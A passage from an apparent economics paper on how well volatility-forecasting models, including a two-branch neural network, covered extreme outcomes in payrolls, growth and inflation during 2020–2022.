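But the interval would probably still have been far too narrow. If an indicator had tripled the standard SV model's estimated volatility beforehand, the fall in payrolls would have been an error of about six standard deviations instead of 18. To estimate a larger effect, the model would have needed past examples of such an extreme rise in claims.

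Infection counts and lockdown announcements gave an earlier and more direct warning, but no model could have estimated their effect on volatility from the previous 60 years of macroeconomic data, so forecasters would have had to use judgement. Judgement may be one reason professional forecasters rarely fail badly. In Goulet Coulombe's comparison of central forecasts, several models predicted next-quarter growth more accurately on average than the Survey of Professional Forecasters, but the survey had much smaller losses when it did worse than the benchmark.

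Having hundreds of indicators did not guarantee wide enough intervals during the inflation surge either. For inflation one quarter ahead, the two-branch network's 68 percent intervals covered 35 of 52 outcomes (67.3 percent) over 2007–2019 and 40 of 64 (62.5 percent) over 2007–2022, so they covered only five of the 12 outcomes from 2020 to 2022. A version with separate branches for inflation expectations, economic slack and commodity prices scored better but also covered only five of the 12.

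The gains for growth could depend on just as few quarters. The network's lead of 0.18 per quarter over the autoregression with SV adds up to about nine log points over the 52 quarters from 2007 to 2019. If two models make the same central forecast and miss by 3, the one with a volatility of 2 scores 2.7 log points higher than the one with a volatility of 1, so three or four such quarters would produce the whole lead.
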